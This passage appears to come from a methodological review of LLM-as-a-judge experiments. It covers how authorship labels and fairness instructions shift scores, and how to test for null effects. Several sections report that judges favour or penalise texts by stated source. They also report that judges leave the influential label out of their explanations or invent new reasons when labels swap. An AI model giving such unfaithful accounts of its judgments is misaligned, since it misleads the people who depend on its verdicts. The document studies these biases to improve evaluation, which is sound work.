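Chae and colleagues repeated the label comparison on research proposals. The self-label again produced higher scores overall, by 0.196 points, so the effect is not limited to lists of story ingredients. But the effect was much smaller for proposals, at about 2% of the scale's 9-point range, compared with about 7% of the 6-point range for the story sets.

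The effect reversed on feasibility, where judges gave lower scores under the self-label than under the other-label. This rules out the simplest account of the bias, that a judge raises every score for text labeled as its own. It also means that a baseline phrase can't be certified as neutral for a judge in general. An experimenter who asked only about feasibility would have found that "another language model" produced higher scores, and one who reported only the overall score would have missed the reversal.

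### How far the two studies disagree

Khullar and colleagues conclude that stating who the author is doesn't reliably make a judge lenient, while Chae and colleagues conclude that a label is enough to shift scores, but their numbers are closer than these conclusions suggest. In Khullar and colleagues' insecure-code test, a model's average ratings under the different statements of authorship were typically within 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, or 5% of the range. Chae and colleagues' label effect was 7% for story sets and 2% for research proposals. The ratings that Khullar and colleagues describe as tightly clustered could therefore contain an effect more than twice as large, relative to the scale, as the 2% effect that Chae and colleagues report as a replication.

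The difference arises largely because Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of stated authorship with the much larger effect of implied authorship, while Chae and colleagues compared the effects of their labels with zero. Also, "within 0.5 points" describes how far apart a few averages lie, but doesn't test whether the self-statement and the other-statement differ. It would be true if the self-statement made every model slightly more lenient, and also if the order varied at random from one model to the next.

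Percentages of the scale are a crude way to compare experiments because judges seldom use the whole scale. In Popov's experiment, three recent models rated documents from 0 to 10, and all 10,944 scores fell between 2.5 and 6.8. A half-point shift would be 5% of the full scale but about 12% of the range the models used. A better comparison would divide each shift by the ordinary spread of scores in that experiment.

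Still, the effect itself could differ between the two tasks. A patch with a planted security hole gives the judge something definite to find, unlike a list of story ingredients. Chae and colleagues suggest that labels have more influence where several judgments are defensible. This is plausible, but the research proposals don't fit it well, since they have no answer key either and the effect there was less than a third as large. The judges also differ, and most of the models in the story experiment are newer than those in the code experiment.

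Popov later tested filenames that name particular models. Judges scored texts from their own model family higher when the filename named that family than when it named a rival. On a scale from 0 to 10, the difference was 0.018 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.019 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (not significant) and 0.157 for Gemini 4 Argon. These effects are much smaller than +0.43, but a name in a filename is also a weaker cue than an opening sentence that tells the judge it made the selection.

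Both main findings could hold for the same judge. Its scores might move by a few percent of the scale when authorship is stated, and far more when the conversation implies it. The practical disagreement is whether "another model wrote this" can stand in for a blind prompt. If the average penalty of 0.28 points scaled proportionally, it would be almost half a point on a 10-point scale, as much as the whole shift some models showed on the essays.

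The direct way to resolve this would be to have the judges rate the same insecure patches under four prompts: one that says "your own patch", one that says "another language model's patch", one with the same sentence but no author, and one with no added sentence. Assuming the difference between two ratings of the same patch has a standard deviation of 1 point, about 200 patches would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point effect for a single judge.

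## Labels that name a human, an expert or an unknown source

If the label "another language model" lowers some judges' scores, an experimenter may instead use a baseline prompt that says a person wrote the item or that its source is unknown. Several experiments have tested such labels, and most of the labels also shift verdicts.

### A person, a model or no source

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models from late 2024 and early 2025 (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements, from 0 to 1, under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person",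 to a person from France, China or the US, to an unspecified LLM, or to one of the four models by name.

The prompts are close to minimal pairs because they add only "written by" and a source. They avoid the extra words that complicate the blind comparison in Chae and colleagues' experiment.

When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. Agreement could be much lower on single topics. For example, DeepSeek's agreement with Grok 2's statements on Taiwan averaged 56%. The experimenters had asked each model for "the right position to hold", so the high averages mostly mean that the four models hold similar positions. Because ratings were already high, a label could lower them more easily than raise them.

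Attributing the statements to an unspecified LLM changed average agreement by −0.85 percentage points for Mistral, −0.53 for DeepSeek, −0.34 for Grok 2 and +0.60 for o3-mini. Attributing them to "a person" raised o3-mini's agreement by 0.67 points and slightly lowered that of the other three. So three judges agreed most when the prompt gave no source, which is when o3-mini agreed least. These shifts are tiny, but they show that "a person" isn't a neutral label either and can raise or lower agreement.

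Adding a nationality had a much larger effect. When the prompt named "a person from China" as the author, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.18 points overall and by 24.43 points on politics and international relations, compared with no source. In one example, its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author became "a person from the USA".

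In these examples, the judges seem to have rated whether the statement suited its supposed author rather than whether they agreed with it. Any descriptive detail in a baseline could have the same effect.

*AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* (2025), the University of Zurich's press release on the study, advises users to remove information about the author and to run the same question with and without a source. This is easy and sensible, as long as users also repeat each prompt to measure how much the scores vary between identical runs. A reliable difference then shows that the source affects the score, but not which score is more accurate.

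### "Unknown" is also a label

In Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah's *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two texts, using 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. People had written all of them. The prompt added a sentence about the source of each text, and the experimenters then swapped the two labels. The possible sentences ended as follows:

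- "was written by a human author"
- "was written by a human expert in the field"
- "was generated by a large language model (LLM)"
- "was generated by an unknown source"

For example, GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when the prompt called it human and the second one unknown, and 64% of the time with the labels reversed. The shift is therefore 14 percentage points. (GPT-4o also strongly favoured whichever story came first, but swapping the labels cancels that preference.)

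| Judge and texts | Human over unknown | Human over LLM | LLM over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | +7 | +4 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | +3 | +6 | +5 |
| GPT-4o, stories | +14 | +16 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | +6 | +22 | +5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank the labels in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. No pair compared an expert with an ordinary human, so they infer the place of "expert" from one judge and one set of texts. On the answers, GPT-4o shifted by 18 points between "expert" and "unknown", compared with 7 points between "human" and "unknown".

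The order at the bottom is also uncertain. With 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points is a net change of four choices. Even if no other choices changed, a sign test would give p = 0.125, and five changes in the same direction would give p = 0.06. "Unknown" ranks below "LLM" in all four comparisons, so it probably ranks last for these two judges, but the size of the penalty is uncertain.

The prompt template had a version without labels, but the paper gives no results for it, so these results don't show whether an "unknown" label has a different effect from no label. There are good reasons to expect that it does. People usually mention that a source is unknown when a reader might have expected a name, so the label can suggest that somebody looked for the author and failed, or that the text is of doubtful origin. It also draws attention to authorship. And its word "generated" hints at a machine, while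 the human labels use "written".

That difference in verbs could explain part of the preference for human labels. Haverals and Martin (2025) tested this possibility in a related experiment, reported in *The human-authorship halo*. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had 13 models choose between Queneau's version and one by GPT-4. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels.

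The original labels were unbalanced, since one named a celebrated author and the other said "AI-generated". Haverals and Martin repeated the test with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". They report a bias of similar size both times. This is a better check than rotating baseline phrases alone, because it rewords both sides of the comparison. The results suggest that a quirk of phrasing is unlikely to explain the bias, at least for literary style, and they rule out "a human wrote this" as a neutral baseline for such a task.

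An item can score lower when its source is not named. In Popov's experiment with filenames, which used much newer judges, his reported contrasts imply that a file named "Document_from_Sergey" scored higher than one named just "Document" by 0.12 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.25 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.09 with Gemini 4 Argon. Naming a rival model instead changed the score relative to "Document" by −0.02, +0.28 and −0.18 respectively. Claude Sonnet 5.5 therefore scored the plain file lower than either kind of named file.

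These averages hide large differences between documents. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a rival's name lowered the score of a teaching assignment by 0.11 and raised that of a chess article by 0.77. A blind score therefore isn't an item's true score, and a label that had no effect on one document's score may still change another's.

### Why the judge's explanation is a poor check

A judge's explanation can omit a label that affected its choice. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, checked whether six judges mentioned the labels in their explanations, using the same two datasets. On the stories, swapping "human" and "LLM" shifted choices toward the human label by 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 45 points (Gemma 3 27B). No judge mentioned the source in more than 1.5% of its explanations. Dates had an even stronger effect on Claude 3 Haiku, whose choices shifted by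 71 points toward stories labeled as written in 2025 over those labeled 1950. Its explanations never mentioned the date.

A judge can also mention a label that barely affects its choices. On the factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, yet swapping the ethnic labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Since a label can change the verdict without being mentioned as well, explanations don't reliably show whether it had an effect.

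The prompt asked only for a brief reason why one text was better, so leaving out the label isn't the same as denying its influence. A direct question might produce more answers that acknowledge it, but the explanations in Haverals and Martin's study suggest that those answers would be hard to trust. One exercise was to tell the story without the letter "e", and GPT-4's version contained nine of them. Judges chose that version in 28.9% of runs with correct labels and 63.9% when the labels presented it as human. GPT-4o mini justified choosing it by praising it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'".

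Haverals and Martin also compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same judge discussed the same texts with the labels swapped. When both explanations cited whether a text obeyed the rules of its style, they used that criterion to favour different texts in 30.1% of pairs. For clarity and coherence, the figure was 9.0%. Some of these reversals would probably have happened without any change of label, since the judges weren't fully consistent across repeated runs. Still, a judge that gives new reasons when the label changes can't reliably report whether the label mattered, so an experimenter has to change the label and compare the verdicts.

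### Model names bring reputations

Naming the other model makes the attribution more specific but also lets whatever the judge has learned about that model affect its judgment. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one blog post for each of ten titles. All three then judged the 30 posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. They voted for the best post on each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

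Posts generally did better when labelled "Claude" and worse when labelled "Gemini". Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, 11.3% when the labels correctly said "Gemini", and 51.4% when they said "Claude". The drop under the correct label shows that Gemini did not simply favour anything labelled as its own.

Claude's votes are harder to interpret. Its share of votes for its own posts rose by 13.3 points under the true label, which Saraf and colleagues describe as intensified self-preference. But real names mix self-preference with reputation, as Chae and colleagues point out. Claude may have favoured posts labelled "Claude" because the label identified them as its own, or because it associates the name with good writing.

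ChatGPT's votes can be used to roughly separate self-preference from reputation. Compared with the condition without labels, posts labeled "Claude" gained 17 points from ChatGPT, while ChatGPT's own posts lost 24.2 when labeled "Gemini", a gap of about 41 points. Claude's votes show a similar gap, with its own posts gaining 13.3 points when labeled "Claude" and losing 28.2 when labeled "Gemini". Neither label names ChatGPT, so self-preference can't explain its gap, and reputation alone could explain Claude's. This is only suggestive, because the competing posts carried different labels in each condition, there were just ten titles, and the paper gives no margins of error.

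(The votes also make the labels look more powerful than the ratings do. Votes moved by up to 50 points and ratings by at most 12. If one post leads another by 0.1 points on every title, a label that costs it 0.2 points reverses every vote. For the same reason, the large shifts in Marioriyad and colleagues' pairwise choices aren't comparable with the small ones in Germani and Spitale's ratings.)

Germani and Spitale's named labels also include a country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", so a change in score could come from the model's reputation, the country, or the judge recognising its own name. The study treats a label with the judge's own name as self-attribution, but this is valid only if the judge can identify that name as its own.

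The label "another model", like Chae and colleagues' labels, avoids the reputation of any particular product, so the result doesn't depend on which companies were well regarded when the judge was trained. But the phrase still implies something about quality, because it attributes the item to a model other than the judge and leaves the judge to assume how capable that model was. A judge trained on many accounts of older chatbots' failings might assume a weak one. None of these experiments tests that explanation, but it would fit the lower scores that most of Chae and colleagues' judges gave under the anonymous other-label.

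The label "unknown source" is therefore a poor substitute for not mentioning an author. Each of the following baselines gives the judge different information and suits a different question.

| Baseline | What the judge learns | What it may also assume | Question the baseline suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of an author | Nothing about authorship | An author guessed from the style or layout | Does stating an author change the verdict? |
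| "An unknown source" | Nobody has identified the author | A doubtful origin, or a machine if the verb is "generated" | Does missing provenance count against an item? |
| "Another model" | A machine other than the judge produced the item | The quality it expects from models in general | Does the judge treat its own work differently from another model's? |
| A named model | Which model produced the item, possibly the judge itself | That model's reputation, and its maker's | Does this particular name help or hurt? |
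| "A human" | A person wrote the item | Authenticity or skill, and typical opinions if the label adds a nationality | Does the judge favour human work over machine work? |

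## A control that found no difference: "own" and "external" judgments

Most of the labels in the experiments so far changed scores or choices. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of label that had almost no effect. Such a result could help an experimenter find a neutral framing, but a study can also miss a real effect if it has too few items or an outcome measure that can barely change.

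In this method, a judge picks an answer, the same model acts as a critic and checks that choice for a named bias, and the judge then decides again with the critique in its prompt. The critic sees which answer the judge chose but not why, so it might endorse the verdict simply because the verdict is its own.

To test this, the experimenters described the verdict to the critic either as "the model's own judgment" or as "a different external model's judgment", and kept the instruction, the answers, the earlier choice and the named bias the same. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero, with 500 items for each of seven biases. For six of the biases, the wrong answer has a misleading feature, such as a fake citation, and the outcome is the percentage of items on which the judge's final choice is the correct answer. For position bias, the outcome is the percentage of items on which the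 verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places.

| Bias toward | No critique | "Own" | "External" | External minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers (verbosity) | 94.0 | 98.2 | 98.4 | +0.2 |
| The first answer listed (position) | 87.4 | 91.2 | 92.0 | +0.8 |
| The majority's opinion (bandwagon) | 95.4 | 96.6 | 96.4 | −0.2 |
| A positive tone (sentiment) | 86.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 | −0.2 |
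| Citations and jargon (authority) | 78.8 | 83.8 | 83.4 | −0.4 |
| Assertive phrasing (confidence) | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 | −0.2 |
| Polished layout (formatting) | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

If the critic were more lenient toward its own verdicts, more errors would remain under the "own" framing, and the last column would be positive. The largest difference is 0.8 points, or four items out of 500, and the two totals over all 3,500 items are equal. Yin and colleagues call the differences negligible and conclude that the gains from self-critique don't come from self-preference.

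That conclusion is slightly beside the point, because a critic that endorsed every verdict would produce no gain. It would be more useful to ask whether self-preference reduces the gain.

### What 500 items can rule out

Position bias has the largest difference. If we treat the two framings as separate samples of 500, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.912 × 0.088 + 0.920 × 0.080) / 500) ≈ 0.0175,

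or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval around the observed 0.8 runs from about −2.6 to +4.2. The whole gain from the critique was only 3.8 points under the "own" framing. So the position result is compatible with no self-preference, but also with enough self-preference to halve what the critique could have gained. On its own, it can't rule out an effect of 2 or 3 points.

This calculation ignores that both framings used the same 500 items. Comparing the outcomes item by item can reduce the noise. If the net difference between framings is small, its standard error is roughly √(d/n), where d is the share of items whose outcome differs between framings and n is the number of items.

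The published totals aren't enough to calculate d. They show only that four more items were consistent under "external" than under "own". If seven items improved and three got worse, the standard error would be 0.6 points and the interval would run from −0.4 to +2.0. But the totals also fit a split in which 44 improved and 40 got worse, and then pairing would not have helped at all.

Telling them apart requires a file with a row for each item and its outcome under each framing. This takes no extra model calls, but it is easy to forget. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when extended reasoning fails, kept individual outcomes for each condition but did not link them across conditions. It therefore compared two conditions using the averages of three runs, although there were 5,000 instances.

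McNemar's test is the usual choice for paired right-or-wrong results. It sets aside the items on which the conditions agree and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin flips would (*When LLMs get significantly worse*, 2026). *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models, this test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than an unpaired formula. One model's judgments under two framings probably agree more often than two different models' judgments do, so the reduction here could be larger.

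Individual outcomes also show whether equal totals hide changes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed models with baseline versions in 1,707 combinations of model and task. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two versions got different items right. The 0.0 for formatting could likewise come from 500 unchanged verdicts or from several changes that cancelled out.

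Repeating each prompt would help further if the judge's answers vary between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise caused by a model's varying answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding tasks, a typical comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Repeats are worthwhile even at temperature zero, where *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

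### Were the repeated figures really repeats?

Yin and colleagues report no reruns of identical prompts, but three tables in their paper give results for what appears to be the same set-up, in which Claude Opus 4.6 critiques its own verdict for a named bias. For position bias, consistency is 0.918 in the main results, 0.912 under the control's "own" framing, and 0.926 in a later comparison of critic prompts. These figures span 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the 0.8-point difference between the "own" and "external" framings.

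The gap between 0.918 and 0.912 could come from rerunning the judge, from a change in the prompt's wording, or from both, so it may not be a reliable noise floor for dismissing the 0.8. The critic prompt printed in the appendix refers to the judge by its model name and doesn't contain the phrase "the model's own judgment". The control must have used a modified version, which the paper doesn't print in full.

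The 0.918 and 0.926 are closer to a true repeat, because both tables describe the critic as the one told the specific bias. But this critic's other six figures are identical in the two tables, which suggests that they come from a single run. There is no explanation for why only the position figure changed, though the cause might be a rerun, a different way of scoring or a misprint.

The main results also differ from the "own" results by 0.8 points on bandwagon bias and 0.6 on authority bias. Averaged over the seven biases, the absolute gap is 0.4 points, compared with 0.3 between "own" and "external". If those gaps are noise, the framing effect is too small to distinguish from it. If they come from wording, replacing a model's name with "the model's own judgment" matters about as much as changing whose judgment it is. Either way, the 0.8-point difference is weak evidence of self-preference,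 but only rerunning the exact prompts would show how large the noise is.

Another problem is that the printed re-evaluation prompt, which the judge sees when it makes its final decision, calls the verdict "your prior evaluation result". If the control left that wording in place, the judge in the "external" condition was first told, as critic, that another model had made the verdict, and then told, when deciding again, that it had made the verdict itself. The control would then test self-preference in the critique but not in the final decision, which determines the accuracy figures. "The model's own judgment" is also a weaker cue than "your own judgment", because a critic could take "the model" to mean some other system.

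### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. If the data aren't surprising, there may be no effect, or the experiment may be too small to detect it. An equivalence test is designed to separate these cases. The experimenter states beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger.

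The standard version consists of two one-sided tests. Suppose the margin is 2 points. One test checks whether the data contradict a true difference of +2 or more, and the other checks whether they contradict −2 or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the experimenter can call the conditions equivalent within 2 points. An equivalent rule, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain, is that the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.)

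Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that combining this with an ordinary test gives four possible outcomes. For example, an effect can be detectably different from zero but small enough to ignore, which is common in very large samples. The result for position bias is undetermined at a margin of 2 points, because the unpaired 90% interval, from −2.1 to +3.7, includes both zero and differences large enough to matter.

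Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, apply this standard to prompt wording. They audited a benchmark that measures how often models give in when a user objects to their answer. On Qwen3-4B, moving an instruction about the reply's format from the objection to the original question changed the rate of giving in by only 0.7 points, and an equivalence test supported the claim of no effect. They never claim a null result just because a test was not significant. This is a sensible rule for baseline phrases too, and Khullar and colleagues' report of "only minor changes" doesn't meet it.

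Choosing the margin is the hard part. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that was about 0.2 standard deviations of its scores, and also reported results for 5 and 7. For a framing control, the margin should depend on the size of the effect that the framing might distort. An uncertainty of 2 points is minor for a 20-point bias, but it exceeds the critique's entire 1.2-point gain on bandwagon bias.

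Yin and colleagues set no margin, and anyone who picks one after seeing their table can pick one that their result meets. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, avoids this problem by reporting the tightest margin its data support. The next table gives that margin for the control, using the unpaired standard errors. The middle column is the gain from the critique under the "own" framing, and all figures are in percentage points.

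| Bias | Gain from the critique | Tightest supported margin |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Position | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Bandwagon | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Sentiment | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Authority | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Confidence | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Formatting | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of the seven | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The average is much more informative than most of the individual rows. It suggests that, for this judge and these items, switching the label changes the final result by less than a point on average, or about a third of the average gain. This is decent evidence against a large, general self-preference in the critique. But the margin is approximate, because some of the biases draw questions from the same collections, and a harmful effect on one bias could cancel a helpful effect on another.

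Linked outcomes would probably tighten every row. Singh gives a formula for the number of items a paired equivalence test needs to have an 80% chance of success when there is no true difference:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

Here m is the margin, and the two constants come from the 5% error rate and the 80% chance of success. If the framings gave different outcomes on 3% of items, a margin of 2 points would require 464 items, so 500 would be just enough. A margin of 1 point would require 1,855. If the outcomes differed on 7.9% of items, even a 2-point margin would require about 1,220.

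### When the measure has little room to move

The confidence row also shows that a narrow margin can be misleading, because even total self-endorsement would barely have shown. The judge was already right on 99.0% of those items without any critique. If the critic had endorsed every verdict under the "own" framing, the result would have fallen from 99.4% to 99.0%, a loss of two items.

Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem in their multiple-choice test. Qwen3-4B gave in to objections only 4.7% of the time even without a format instruction, so any further reduction from adding one would be hard to detect. They also tested the model on open-ended answers, where it gave in 35.6% of the time, so the rate had room to rise or fall. A framing control could create the same room by using items that the judge often gets wrong.

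Accuracy is also an indirect measure of endorsement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 440 of 500 verdicts start out correct. The review overturns 30 wrong verdicts and 10 correct ones under the "external" framing, and 20 wrong ones and no correct ones under the "own" framing. Accuracy rises to 460 out of 500 both times, but the judge keeps 20 more of its verdicts under the "own" framing. For authority bias, Yin and colleagues report that self-critique corrected 28 of 106 wrong verdicts and overturned no correct ones, but they don't give this breakdown for the two framings. The critic's "Yes" or "No" answer to whether it found bias would be an even more direct measure.

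Using questions with known answers also makes a label's effect harder to detect. A label might make a judge slightly more favourable toward an answer without changing its choice, as long as the other answer is plainly better. An open-ended score can show such a shift, as with the 0.43-point difference between labels that Chae and colleagues found on a seven-point scale. So the control doesn't show that "a different external model" would be neutral in a prompt that asks for a rating of an essay. Yin and colleagues note that their three new benchmarks use questions with unambiguous answers and may not carry over to subjective tasks.

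A similar control did find a large difference in how often a model changed its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B questions about the latitude of cities, which it answered correctly about three quarters of the time. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model, and answered again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer and 32.5% when the prompt hid it. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size, the rates were 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

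Gemma 3 12B may have differed from Claude Opus 4.6 partly because it is a much smaller and older model. But Kumaran and colleagues also gave self-preference more opportunity to appear. The questions were hard enough for the model to reconsider, its answer appeared in its own earlier turn of the conversation, and the hidden-answer condition showed how often it switched without seeing any earlier answer. Yin and colleagues' control has no blind condition, so it would miss any effect that the two labels share.

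## What "judge fairly" and "be objective" do to a judge

"Judge this fairly" and "objectively judge this" don't mention authorship, so they avoid one problem with labels such as "another model" and "unknown source". But both are instructions about how to judge, so they could change a score even though they sound bland. Many judge prompts already contain a similar instruction, so a baseline may include a fairness phrase before the experimenter adds one.

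### The impartial-judge prompt

The best-known instruction to judge fairly is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of LLM judges. The study's prompt for comparing two chatbot answers begins "Please act as an impartial judge" and lists qualities to consider, such as helpfulness and accuracy. It then warns the judge not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect the verdict, and adds "Be as objective as possible". The prompt for scoring a single answer keeps the opening and the call for objectivity but omits the three warnings.

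The judges showed the biases anyway. In one test, Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's figure to 56.2%, although the prompt had told it to ignore names. In a length-bias test, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of the list it already contained in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

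These judges are long out of date, and the comparisons never removed the warnings. The warnings didn't eliminate the biases, but the biases might have been even larger without them.

The prompt spread widely. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) took it from the code of RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) repeats the pairwise version almost word for word. It uses the same prompt for its own method and all the methods it is compared with, which is good practice but means that the results can't show what the fairness wording does.

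Shorter forms are still in use in 2026. The main prompt in *The Coin Flip Judge?* opens with "You are an impartial judge", and Yin and colleagues tell the judge in their standard prompt to avoid bias and be "as objective as possible". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers, along with more direct remedies such as judging each pair in both orders. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey cites "you are an impartial judge" as a popular prompt formula that few people have properly tested.

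An experimenter who adds "objectively judge this" to one of these templates is therefore testing a second request for objectivity. If it changes nothing, the first request may already have had whatever effect such a phrase can have, and the result may not hold for a prompt without that first request.

### Three ways the phrase can fail as a control

As a control, the phrase is as long as "you wrote this patch" but doesn't name an author, so comparing the two would cancel out any effect of adding a sentence.

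Telling a judge to be fair or objective may itself change how strictly it scores. "Objectively" could encourage it to look for faults, while "fairly" can mean either "without favouritism" or "not too harshly". The two words could therefore move scores in opposite directions, and an average over both could be close to the bare prompt's score even though each had an effect.

The phrase may also suggest that the experimenter expects a bias. People seldom ask for fairness unless something threatens it, so the judge could start correcting for a bias it doesn't have. If the judge does have the bias under study, the request might reduce it.

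The consequences of adding "judge this fairly" depend on which prompts contain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch scores 6.0 when the judge sees it blind and 6.8 when the prompt says "you wrote this patch". Suppose also that the fairness phrase lowers every score by 0.3 and halves the effect of self-attribution.

| Prompts that contain "judge this fairly" | Score as "your patch" | Baseline score | Difference |
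|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Baseline only | 6.8 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| "Your patch" only | 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 6.1 | 5.7 | 0.4 |

The bias looks larger than it is when only the baseline includes the phrase, as in Khullar and colleagues' rotation. When both prompts include it, the added strictness cancels but the reduction in bias remains. The 0.4 correctly measures the bias of a judge that has been asked to be fair, but reporting it as the same judge's bias without that request would be a mistake.

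### How far an instruction can move scores

Some instructions about strictness shift scores by much more than the 0.3 in this example. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) compared judges given a strict or lenient role with an ordinary judge on two tasks, grading Korean essays and rating summaries. Averaged over six judge models, the strict role lowered scores by 0.754 on the essays and 0.613 on the summaries. The lenient role changed them by only +0.086 and −0.057. An experimenter who tested only the lenient wording might have concluded that such instructions have little effect on these judges.

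The strict role had no statistically detectable effect on the judges' rankings. This makes sense if a judge lowers every item's score by about the same amount. A fairness phrase in one prompt could likewise shift average ratings without changing the AUROC.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found an even larger shift when they asked for strict scoring on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score for unaltered answers fell from about 8.5 to about 5.5. They also measured how much judges lowered a score when the answer came with an unfavourable cue, such as a note that most reviewers had disliked it. Across seven judges, the average penalty under the strict prompt ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. They gave the strict instruction both with and without the cue. Had they given it in only one condition, the three-point shift would have obscured these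 much smaller penalties. They report the same pattern of bias under strict and non-strict prompts.

These figures show that wording about how to judge can have a larger effect than the bias under study. They don't predict the effect of "judge this fairly", which is a much weaker instruction than "be strict".

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model and prompt design and also found that more detailed prompts made judges stricter. The overall effect on leniency was 18.1%, in the same direction for nine of ten models. Accuracy hardly differed between designs, averaging 96.5% and never falling below 92.7%. A phrase can therefore change how readily a judge approves things without changing its accuracy, so an experimenter who uses approval rates needs to check whether the phrase shifts them.

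### The missing on/off test

The obvious experiment is to run the same judge with and without "be objective", "be fair" or "act as an impartial judge", and change nothing else. Searches of recent preprints turned up no such test, though one may exist elsewhere. Its absence there is surprising given how many people have copied such wording.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* comes closest. It compares two prompts that it treats as equivalent, one calling the model "an impartial judge" and the other asking it to act as "a fair and unbiased evaluator". GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged ten pairs of answers 20 times under each prompt. The majority verdict changed between prompts on two pairs for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini, a quarter of the cases overall.

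But the prompts also differ in other ways. The "impartial" prompt lists helpfulness, correctness and completeness as criteria, while the "fair" prompt asks which answer better satisfies the user and tells the judge to think step by step. Any of these differences could have changed a verdict. And because both prompts ask for fairness, the comparison can't show what happens when a prompt doesn't.

Some of the changes may also be noise. Suppose a judge picks the first answer 55% of the time under either prompt and never declares a tie. Two sets of 20 runs would then produce opposite majorities about 30% of the time. Most pairs in the main experiment were less evenly split than this, so chance probably doesn't explain all five changes. Checking this would have required two sets of runs under the same prompt.

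Padolsey did test one sentence from the 2023 prompt. When the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)", telling judges to "avoid any position biases" increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. The effect was different with other labels, and in one set-up that had been more balanced, judges given the instruction chose option A only 26.6% of the time. He doesn't report the number of trials, so it is hard to know how precise these figures are.

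One possible explanation is overcorrection. Much of the writing about position bias describes a preference for the first answer, so a judge that tries to compensate may move toward the second, whatever its original preference was. Suggesting that a bias is expected carries this risk, but the sentence names a particular bias, and "judge this fairly" might be too vague to have the same effect.

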